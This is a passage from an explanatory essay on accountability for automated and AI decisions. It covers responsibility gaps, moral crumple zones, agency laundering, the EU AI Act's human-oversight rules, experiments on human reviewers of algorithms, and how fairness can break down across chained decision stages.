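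For machine learning, the hardest part is establishing the causal model. To work out k, an investigator has to know what the system would have done if someone earlier in the process had acted differently, and often nobody knows this.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In a many-hands case the culpable people exist, however hard they are to find. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with machines that learn there may be nobody to find. Imagine a hospital delivery robot that learns to save time by cutting through a waiting area, and one day knocks a visitor down. Matthias's argument, applied to the robot, goes like this:

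1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which means knowing enough about how it will behave and being able to choose otherwise.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator has that control, so one of them is responsible when it does harm.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience after it leaves the factory.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict, even in principle, everything it will do.
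5. So neither has the control that responsibility requires, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for the collision.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. The argument also depends on the robot itself not being responsible, and few people dispute this for current machines. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, on the ground that none of their users, developers or deployers has complete control over them.

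The argument is weakest in its first premise, or at least in how much knowledge that premise demands. The owner of a dog that bites can't predict which visitor it will bite, but is still to blame for leaving the gate open. Similarly, the hospital could not have predicted this particular collision, but it could easily have predicted that a robot choosing its own routes among frail people would hit one sooner or later. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for responsibility, the gap shrinks to harms that no reasonable person would have expected, which people have long called accidents.

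Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomy" confuses two meanings of the word and draws attention away from the people who set the system's permissions, trained it and put it into service. Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use the word for a being that can give itself moral laws.

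In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways. They judge character, demand reasons and impose sanctions, and if one of these fails, the others remain. He thinks the practice is flexible enough to include machines, since people can correct or restrict them. He seems right that there are several options, but his argument about machines seems less convincing. Retraining a robot that has hit a visitor may well prevent another collision, but it gives the injured visitor nobody to question.

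John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he considers choices in which every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. The doctor can pretend the choice was not tragic or take on the guilt, which harms people who must do so repeatedly. Danaher argues that handing the choice to a machine will sometimes do less harm than either. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka defends nearly the opposite position. Judges and doctors already have a relationship with the people they decide about, and Susienka argues that outsourcing the decision degrades the dignity of both sides, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion a human expert would.

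The disagreement is about whether the patient who loses the ventilator is entitled to have somebody bear the weight of that decision. Whoever is right, Danaher's argument covers few of the decisions that governments and companies have automated, because most of them, like checking a welfare recipient's payslips, did not involve a tragic choice.

### Four gaps, and what would count as control

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is four gaps with different causes. They therefore doubt that one new law or technical tool could close them all. They disagree both with those who think the gap is unavoidable and with those who think it is imaginary.

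A culpability gap, the kind Matthias had in mind, occurs when there is harm but nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap occurs when the people using a system cannot explain their own conduct, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient why she followed a recommendation. A public accountability gap is the same failure between institutions and citizens, as when an agency cannot account for a policy to a parliament or a tribunal. An active responsibility gap occurs when the people who design or run a system do not know what they should do to prevent future harm, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

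A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If a court finds a manufacturer negligent, that settles culpability, but the doctor still cannot answer the patient. Better explanations would help the doctor but do little for engineers who have no time to test for dangers. Robodebt had a rather small culpability gap, since lawyers had warned that averaging might be unlawful and officials concealed it. The failure was mostly of public accountability, which more explainable software would not have fixed. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a further gap, which arises when a robot takes instructions from other machines and no identifiable consent covers its specific physical action.

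Santoni de Sio had already worked on how to prevent such gaps. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), he and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. One test is to change the reasons and see whether the system's behaviour changes. A speed bump fails this test because it jolts an approaching ambulance even though there is an excellent reason to let it through.

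The second condition is tracing. For any outcome, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine directly. The hospital robot could meet the tracking condition with nobody watching if it slowed down near anyone on crutches. A guard who clicks "approve" every few seconds without knowing how the robot chooses its routes doesn't help meet either condition. A system can also meet one condition and fail the other. If the robot behaves well for years after the last engineer who understood it has left, it meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition, even though nobody has been hurt yet.

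The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. The hospital wants fast deliveries and the visitor wants a clear path to a chair, so a robot that perfectly tracks the hospital's reasons might still run people down. Both conditions are also matters of degree, and neither has a threshold that regulators could use to decide how much is enough.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

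People often blame the wrong person, or only one of the several people responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open. A control panel light went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators believed it was shut, misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. They received much of the early blame. Elish's other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot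 disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude had to take over. They stalled the aircraft. The prosecution of the test driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash also raises the question of how much blame the human operator should bear.

The operators in these cases made serious mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but she objects that their share of the blame exceeded their share of the control. Chockler and Halpern's measure helps explain how that happens. The plant's operators were probably decisive, because they could have prevented the damage by leaving the cooling water on, but the panel's designers may have been equally decisive. An inquiry that works backwards and stops at the first decisive person will always stop at the operator. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) warns of the same outcome for people who direct swarms of robots in emergencies.

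Most moral crumple zones are less dramatic than a plane crash. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI or other decision software in healthcare, finance or management. The clinicians still made the final decision, but at the banks, software approved or refused each loan and staff had to explain the result to the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said one. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only apologize. Branch managers knew that some bankruptcies had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but had hardly any way to enter that into the system.

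In the management cases, software assigned shifts or recommended whom to hire, and following it became the default. A recruiting director said that people had to justify themselves to the team only if they disagreed with the recommendation. Lee and colleagues call the general pattern an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes they no longer have the authority to decide.

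With 16 interviews, the study can show that such arrangements exist but not how common they are. Nearly all the loan cases come from banks and nearly all the default-setting cases from management, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the software's role from that of the industry. The bank staff also described having to explain decisions without knowing the reasons, which is different from losing a job over the machine's mistake.

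Other research supports this. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) describes how frontline workers in on-demand ride-pooling smooth things over when an algorithm's decision is not what a user expected, work that is largely invisible. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarises a field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, who followed workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years. The workers had to defend the AI's decisions to customers or colleagues, and those who learned nothing more from these conversations often came under pressure to go along with the AI.

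Managers can also shift responsibility onto the machine. In an experiment that Krass describes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues gave HR and finance managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, others that an AI team member named Alex-3 had, and the rest that a human colleague named Alex had. The label made no significant difference across all 813 managers in the analysis.

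Calling an AI an "employee" rather than a "tool" did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026) reports that managers who thought they were checking the work of an "AI employee" found 17 percent fewer errors than those checking a "tool", and their requests for further review rose by 22 percentage points from a baseline of 50 percent. They also assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves. Wiles and colleagues compare this to a game of hot potato. The result deserves some caution because this was not the main subgroup comparison the researchers preregistered, and some of the estimates are noisy.

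One popular remedy is to name a human who is accountable for each AI decision. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group recommended this in September 2026, after surveying a panel of 29 experts. They also recommended holding developers and the deploying company responsible, but SmarterArticles points out that naming a person is much easier than building a system of shared responsibility. If the named person can't change or stop the AI system, the company has only chosen in advance who will take the blame.

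### Agency laundering

Someone with real control may also use a machine to hide that control. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, start with an example that involves no technology. A university department chair wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it. To avoid colleagues' anger, the chair appoints a committee of people certain to vote for abolition, then tells those who lose out that the committee decided.

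Rubel and colleagues define laundering by five conditions. A party is morally responsible for some matter, gives another person or process a causal part in it, and presents that person or process as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable. Doing so obscures the first party's own causal part, and as a result the first party fails to account properly for what happened. The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. For example, a chair may appoint a committee out of a commitment to democratic government, while expecting the same vote. The chair owes colleagues an explanation for appointing the committee, but can give a true one and has hidden nothing they have a right to know.

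The ride-hailing company Uber used two similar methods to keep drivers working. Its app reminded them when they were close to an earnings goal. Rubel and colleagues see no laundering in this, because Uber was open about wanting drivers on the road. The app also predicted times of high "surge" prices, but the drivers who responded made a surge less likely. Those who arrived to find ordinary fares were told that the market set the price. Blaming the market hid Uber's role in designing the pricing system and sending the prediction.

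Houston's school district dismissed teachers partly on scores from an algorithm called EVAAS, which it defended as a reliable measure of students' progress. Even if it was, a student's progress is not the same as one teacher's contribution to it, so the scores could not support the district's claim that the teachers were ineffective. Rubel and colleagues argue that the harm went beyond secrecy, because the district misled teachers who wanted reasons.

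The definition does not require anyone to intend the concealment. This makes it easier to apply but also rather broad, since a company might meet it just because its press office was confused. It is still useful for checking claims of a responsibility gap. Laundering is possible only if somebody is responsible, and a launderer's best defence is that nobody could have known what the machine would do. An investigator who hears that defence should find out who chose the machine, what they knew about it and what they gained.

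### When responsibility drains away between AI agents

When AI agents pass work to one another, the problem of many hands returns, with fewer people involved. SmarterArticles describes a framework in the journal *Digital Society* that calls the result a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of a workflow. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains one way this can happen. The AI agent that assigns the tasks has nominal authority but sees little of how the others reason, while an agent further down controls what happens but lacks the wider context. In a human organisation, a chain of command at least settles who bears ultimate responsibility. Thompson thought that answer too crude, but it may be better than having no answer.

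*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes the stronger claim that causation is so spread out among developers, platform operators and the people who maintain add-on skills that no party does enough to deserve blame. The voting example shows why this does not follow from the number of contributors alone. If a platform operator could have blocked the harmful action, it was decisive, no matter how many others were too. Whether it deserves blame then depends on what it knew or should have known.

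Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, attribute the problem to the speed of the work. In their example, AI agents write changes to a program, automatic tests check them and a person approves each one. They define a responsibility vacuum as a decision that takes effect although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a change, and so can properly review 24 in an eight-hour day. If the AI agents produce 240 a day, the reviewer has two minutes for each, and approval becomes a formality. The reviewer's name is still on every change, and the records look the same as they did when the reviewer read the code.

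Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automatic tests can make this worse, because a hurried reviewer looks at the passed tests instead of the code. Even sound tests may not check whether the change does what people wanted.

Their paper presents no data, and its argument assumes that managers favour speed over careful review and that nobody is responsible for whole batches of changes. A company can change both conditions. It could limit its AI agents' output to what its reviewers can read, or give one person the time and authority to answer for each batch. If it does neither, the reviewer may have had no real chance to catch the fault, but the managers who set the pace had a choice. Thompson's questions about contribution, knowledge and compulsion apply to those managers as usual.

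## Can a human overseer keep decisions fair and accountable?

Lawmakers often rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Human oversight means that a person monitors a system and can correct, override or stop it. Researchers have tested how well people do this, with mixed and often disappointing results.

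### What Article 14 requires

Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

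- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

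None of these requirements is binding yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

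Article 14 also does not specify what an overseer does. At a bank that uses software to assess loans, one officer might approve each decision after reading the application and the software's recommendation, before the applicant hears anything. Another might monitor the software as it makes decisions and step in when something looks wrong. A third might set policy for the system without reading any applications, by choosing which loans it may handle, how many errors are tolerable and when to withdraw it.

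An officer who approves each loan can see that an applicant's income has an extra zero, but may not read enough files to notice that the software refuses women more often than similar men. An officer who sets policy can find that pattern in the monthly figures, but won't see errors in individual applications. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of how the AI performs over many cases, and add a compliance layer to enforce regulations and contracts. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a reviewer's signature alone doesn't show that oversight is working.

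### Ben Green's objection, and the reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining the word. Green found that most of the evidence contradicted the assumption behind all of them, that people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

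Green's second objection is that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because judges kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence. If it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough, because leaving judges discretion doesn't show that it is.

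The reviewer can then become a moral crumple zone, taking blame for a system that other people chose. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not made the decision to buy the system.

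Defenders of oversight can reply that many of these failures come from badly designed jobs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt four requirements for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly.

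In an office, whether an overseer can meet these requirements depends on their authority, information, competence, time and incentives. A reviewer with ten seconds per file cannot learn enough to judge it, even if every document is on the screen. A recruiter who has to justify every disagreement with the software, but never has to justify agreeing, has an incentive to agree.

Green accepts that better design could help, and mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Oversight is also hard in principle. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it is supposed to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

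Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm, give evidence that its form of human oversight works, and publish both for public review and approval before using the system. This is compatible with the reply, since an agency that had met the conditions for good oversight could produce the evidence. But the process is vulnerable to dishonest documents. For example, cabinet approved Robodebt on a proposal that did not mention income averaging.

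### What experiments on reviewers found

Green's argument rests partly on two experiments that Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen published in 2019. Participants, who were not judges, predicted outcomes such as whether a defendant would be arrested again, some with an algorithm's advice and some without. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, participants with advice did better than those without it but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Summaries of the results can therefore seem to conflict, because some stress that the advice improved people's accuracy and others that people used it badly.

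In a hypothetical case, people are right 60 percent of the time unaided and 65 percent with an algorithm's advice, while the algorithm alone is right 70 percent of the time. The advice has made people more accurate, but their decisions are still less accurate than the algorithm's. Deciding whether to give judges a risk score requires comparing their decisions with and without it, while checking whether human review protects defendants from the score requires comparing the judges' advised decisions with the algorithm's own.

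Green and Chen also found racial bias in how participants used the advice. Participants used the algorithm's predictions better when they were asked to make their own first, but explanations of the predictions did not help.

#### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to return. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" AI, which did not.

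Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs after seeing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers gave 460 professionals no AI, 474 the fair AI and 477 the generic AI. They told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

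The professionals followed the generic AI just as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but were still biased by nationality. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians.

The professionals followed the AI only loosely. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the AI. As a result, they probably discriminated less against women than the generic AI would have by itself. But their oversight did not prevent the AI from turning a preference for women into a preference for men.

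A real recruiter knows more about applicants than six characteristics and has more at stake than a few euros. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. These responses probably do carry over to real offices.

#### Judges and social workers

American judges have used risk scores for years, and they override them often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial, in which judges saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. In 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time. They were wrong about who would reoffend as often as judges who did not see it.

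That trial tested whether the score helps judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges' own decisions with the score's recommendations. They found that following the recommendations would have imposed cash bail on more people unnecessarily, so keeping the human was worthwhile in this case. In a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, however, simulations showed that a purpose-built algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent, compared with judges' actual decisions. Whether a judge improves on an algorithm therefore depends on the algorithm.

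Whether oversight helps also depends on the judge. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some beat the algorithm by overriding it. These judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not take into account. Those who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though an address is a weak predictor of risk. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the algorithm's advice in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences.

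Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges rely too much on these tools, and in Virginia the tool's influence faded with time. Green's concern about automation bias therefore applies less to judges than to the London police, who believed matches from facial recognition about three times as often as those matches were right. The evidence more strongly supports the concern about bad overrides.

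*Better Together?* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial in child protection. Staff could see an algorithm's risk score for one group of referred children but not for the other. The tool reduced racial disparities in harm among children with low scores.

#### Developers and software agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used AI agents that plan and write code. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could delete, agreeing on a plan with it and breaking large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work, but reviewed the result afterwards.

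Some users reviewed the agent's code thoroughly. One read and approved every line because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Others took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the code. They also tended to trust the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One who had never used a particular software library said, "I usually will have to trust the model."

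These interviews cannot show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, and most of the tasks were small. Developers who hand over longer tasks will have more code to review and less idea of how the agent arrived at it.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer checks all 10,000, corrects 40 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns 1 percent of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 80 errors, leaving 120, but adds 98 new ones by overturning 1 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions. The agency ends up with 218 errors, 18 more than if nobody had checked.

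The reviewer in this example is quite careful and wrongly reverses only 1 percent of the correct decisions. But there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even this low rate produces many new errors. Any of the following changes would make the review worthwhile.

| Change | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 |
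| Reviewer catches 60% of errors | 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| Reviewer wrongly overturns only 0.5% | 200 | 80 | 49 | 169 |
| Reviewer sees only the 1,000 most doubtful cases, which contain 120 of the errors | 200 | 48 | 9 | 161 |
| Software is worse and makes 500 errors | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |

In general, let p be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

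c × p > f × (1 − p).

When 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if the share of errors they catch is more than 49 times the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn. In the example, the reviewer catches 40 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns 1 percent of the correct decisions, so the review adds more errors than it removes. With the other rate unchanged, the reviewer would break even by catching 49 percent of the errors or by wrongly overturning about 0.8 percent of the correct decisions.

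The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a human reviewer to fix more errors than they introduce. If the software made only 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who caught 40 percent of them would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.2 percent of the correct decisions to reduce the total. Pretrial risk scores are far less accurate. On a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report results between 0.64 and 0.73, so judges have plenty of opportunity to improve on the scores by disagreeing with them.

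Sending the reviewer only doubtful cases looks like the best option in the table, and it gives the reviewer ten times as long for each one. If the extra time raised the catch rate to 70 percent, the agency would end up with about 125 errors. But this works only if the agency can tell which cases are doubtful. No one would review the 80 errors outside the selected group.

An agency should not weigh all errors equally, as a simple count does. If the 80 errors the reviewer fixes wrongly deny families benefits, and the 98 new ones are small overpayments, most people would accept 218 errors with review over 200 without it. The review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least about 1.23 times as bad as an overpayment.

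Total errors can also fall while one group does worse. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 people belong to a minority, and 40 of the software's 200 errors are about them. The reviewer who wrongly overturns 0.5 percent of correct decisions brings total errors down to 169. That reviewer fixes 16 of the 40 errors about the minority, but 40 of the 49 new errors are also about them. Errors about the minority rise from 40 to 64 while errors about everyone else fall from 160 to 105, yet an agency that publishes only the total would report an improvement.

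A reviewer can also help in ways this calculation leaves out, such as listening to an objection, or noticing that several strange refusals have the same cause and reporting it. If one faulty rule produced 150 of the 200 errors, a report that led the agency to correct the rule would do more good than checking all 10,000 files. But somebody has to be responsible for reading the report and changing the rule.

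### Span of control and alarm fatigue

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on workload. Managers use the term span of control for the number of people one supervisor can direct properly, and the same limit applies to machines. Suppose each AI system needs a person's attention for two minutes, three times an hour. Ten systems would fill the whole hour. Eight would take 48 minutes, but if three needed help at once, two would have to wait. An organisation therefore has to plan for busy moments as well as for the average, particularly if a delay can hurt someone.

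In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They managed better when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors participants caught, but they show how a caseload can push people to check only a sample, regardless of their instructions.

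Software can alert a human overseer when a decision looks wrong, but many false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which people start to respond slowly or ignore every alarm. The problem is familiar to hospital staff who work among constantly beeping monitors.

False alarms are hard to avoid when errors are rare. In the example of 10,000 decisions, suppose the alarm detects 90 percent of the 200 errors and also goes off for 5 percent of the correct decisions. It will sound 670 times, 180 times for errors and 490 times for correct decisions. Because most of the alarms are false, a reviewer who learns from experience will expect each one to be false.

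The agency could make the alarm less sensitive, so that it detects 70 percent of the errors and goes off for only 1 percent of the correct decisions. More than half of its 238 alarms would then be real, but it would miss 60 errors instead of 20. The better setting depends on what the reviewer does with the alarms, so the agency has to test the alarm and the reviewer together. Monitoring a moving vehicle is harder, because a driver may have only seconds to take over.

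### Who answers for the quality of oversight

The reviewer controls very little of what makes oversight work. Managers set the caseload, choose what appears on the screen and decide whether an override needs a written justification. The organisation should therefore answer for how many errors its review process catches and how many it creates, while the reviewer should answer for their own conduct. A reviewer who approved every file unread deserves blame if they had 20 minutes for each one, but mostly not if they had 15 seconds, though they should have told a manager, if they could, that the time was too short.

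The AI Act divides these duties rather awkwardly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, whom the provider may never meet. Its causes include how the work is organised as well as how the system is designed. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but even competent people can have more cases than they can properly review.

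Awareness of a risk may also do little by itself. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as much as others followed the fair one. The experiment does not directly test Article 14's requirement, which concerns overseers' awareness of their own tendency to rely on AI, because the professionals were warned only about the AI's bias. The result is still a reason to doubt safeguards that depend on telling people to be careful.

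To prove automation bias, a regulator has to show that a reviewer relied on the machine too much. That requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which Laux and Ruschemeier point out is often difficult to say. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer exists, has had training and can press a stop button, but the reviewer who turned 200 errors into 218 could still pass it.

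An organisation can get better evidence by mixing in test cases whose right answers it already knows. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A benefits office could add invented files, some with a wrong decision and some with a correct one, and measure how often reviewers catch the wrong decisions and how often they mistakenly reverse the correct ones. It would have to keep the invented files away from real payments and make them realistic enough that staff could not pick them out.

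The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises a Joint Research Centre study, also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This data can help reviewers improve, but managers could also use it to punish them for a caseload they did not choose. The organisation should therefore publish the workload along with the error rates for each affected group, so that a regulator can see whether reviewers had a fair chance to decide well.

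## Does fairness survive when decisions pass through several machines?

Error rates for each group can help a regulator judge one system and its reviewers. But a job application may pass through a program that sorts CVs, another that scores interviews, and a recruiter who chooses from the remaining applicants. Each step can treat two groups almost alike while the process as a whole does not.

### Two fair stages, one unfair process

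American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb to look for discrimination in hiring. An analyst divides each group's pass rate by the pass rate of the most successful group. According to AI Audits USA, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of potential adverse impact, which is a reason to look closer but does not prove that the employer broke the law.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs. A CV screener passes 50 percent of group A and 42.5 percent of group B. The ratio is 0.85, so the screener meets the four-fifths rule. A second program scores interviews and passes the same percentages of those who remain in each group. That leaves 250 people from group A (25 percent) and about 181 from group B (18.1 percent). The ratio for the whole process is 0.72, below the 0.8 that the rule requires.

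This calculation assumes that the second program's pass rates hold among people who have already passed the first. A vendor that tests its product only on its own pool of people cannot know whether they do. If both programs reward the same qualities, everyone who passes the first may pass the second, and the final ratio stays at 0.85. If the programs favour different members of group B, the combined process may select nobody from that group, even though each program scored 0.85 in its own test.

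When the assumption holds, small differences accumulate quickly. A ratio of r at each of n stages gives a final ratio of rⁿ. Five stages at 0.95 give a final ratio of 0.77, even though each stage looks nearly equal. To finish at 0.80 or better, a two-stage process needs about 0.89 at each stage and a five-stage process about 0.96.

A later stage can also offset a disparity from an earlier one. If a screener passes 50 percent of group A and 37.5 percent of group B, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the interview stage then passes 40 percent of the remaining group A candidates and 50 percent of those from group B, the final rates are 20 and 18.75 percent, a ratio of 0.94. American employers cannot rely on this as a defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test at an earlier stage, since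 people who failed the test gain nothing when the employer promotes others from their group. An employer therefore has to check each stage as well as the whole process.

### What Dwork and Ilvento proved

The four-fifths rule compares groups. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly work with individual fairness, the idea that similar people should have similar chances. Somebody first has to decide how different any two people u and v are for a particular task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call this distance D(u, v). If p(u) and p(v) are the two people's chances of a favourable decision, the system is individually fair if

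|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

for every pair. Two equally suitable people have a distance of 0, so they must have exactly the same chance.

An employer and a seller of household goods might both bid for the only advertising space on a website. Ana and Ben are equally suited to the job, so the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.8. Ana has just had a baby and is likely to be shopping, so the seller bids for her with probability 0.6 and for Ben with probability 0.1. Each advertiser is fair by the standards of its own task. But the seller pays more and wins whenever both bid, so Ana sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and Ben with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

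Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ, some decision rules are fair separately but unfair when the tasks compete, however the system breaks ties. They also cite an observational study by Lambrecht and Tucker, in which advertisements meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because some groups' attention was in greater demand.

If the employer noticed that too few women were seeing its advertisement, it might bid more for women. It would then reach more of the women the seller does not want, but the seller would still outbid it for new mothers. The figures for women would look fine, and the employer might have no way to tell that new mothers were missing the advertisement, because collecting data on who is a parent may be illegal.

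The website could solve the problem by tossing a coin to choose an advertiser before considering who the visitor is, then applying that advertiser's rule. Ana and Ben would each see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. But the space would be empty more often, which the website's owner may not like. Ana's chance of seeing either advertisement would fall from 0.92 to 0.7.

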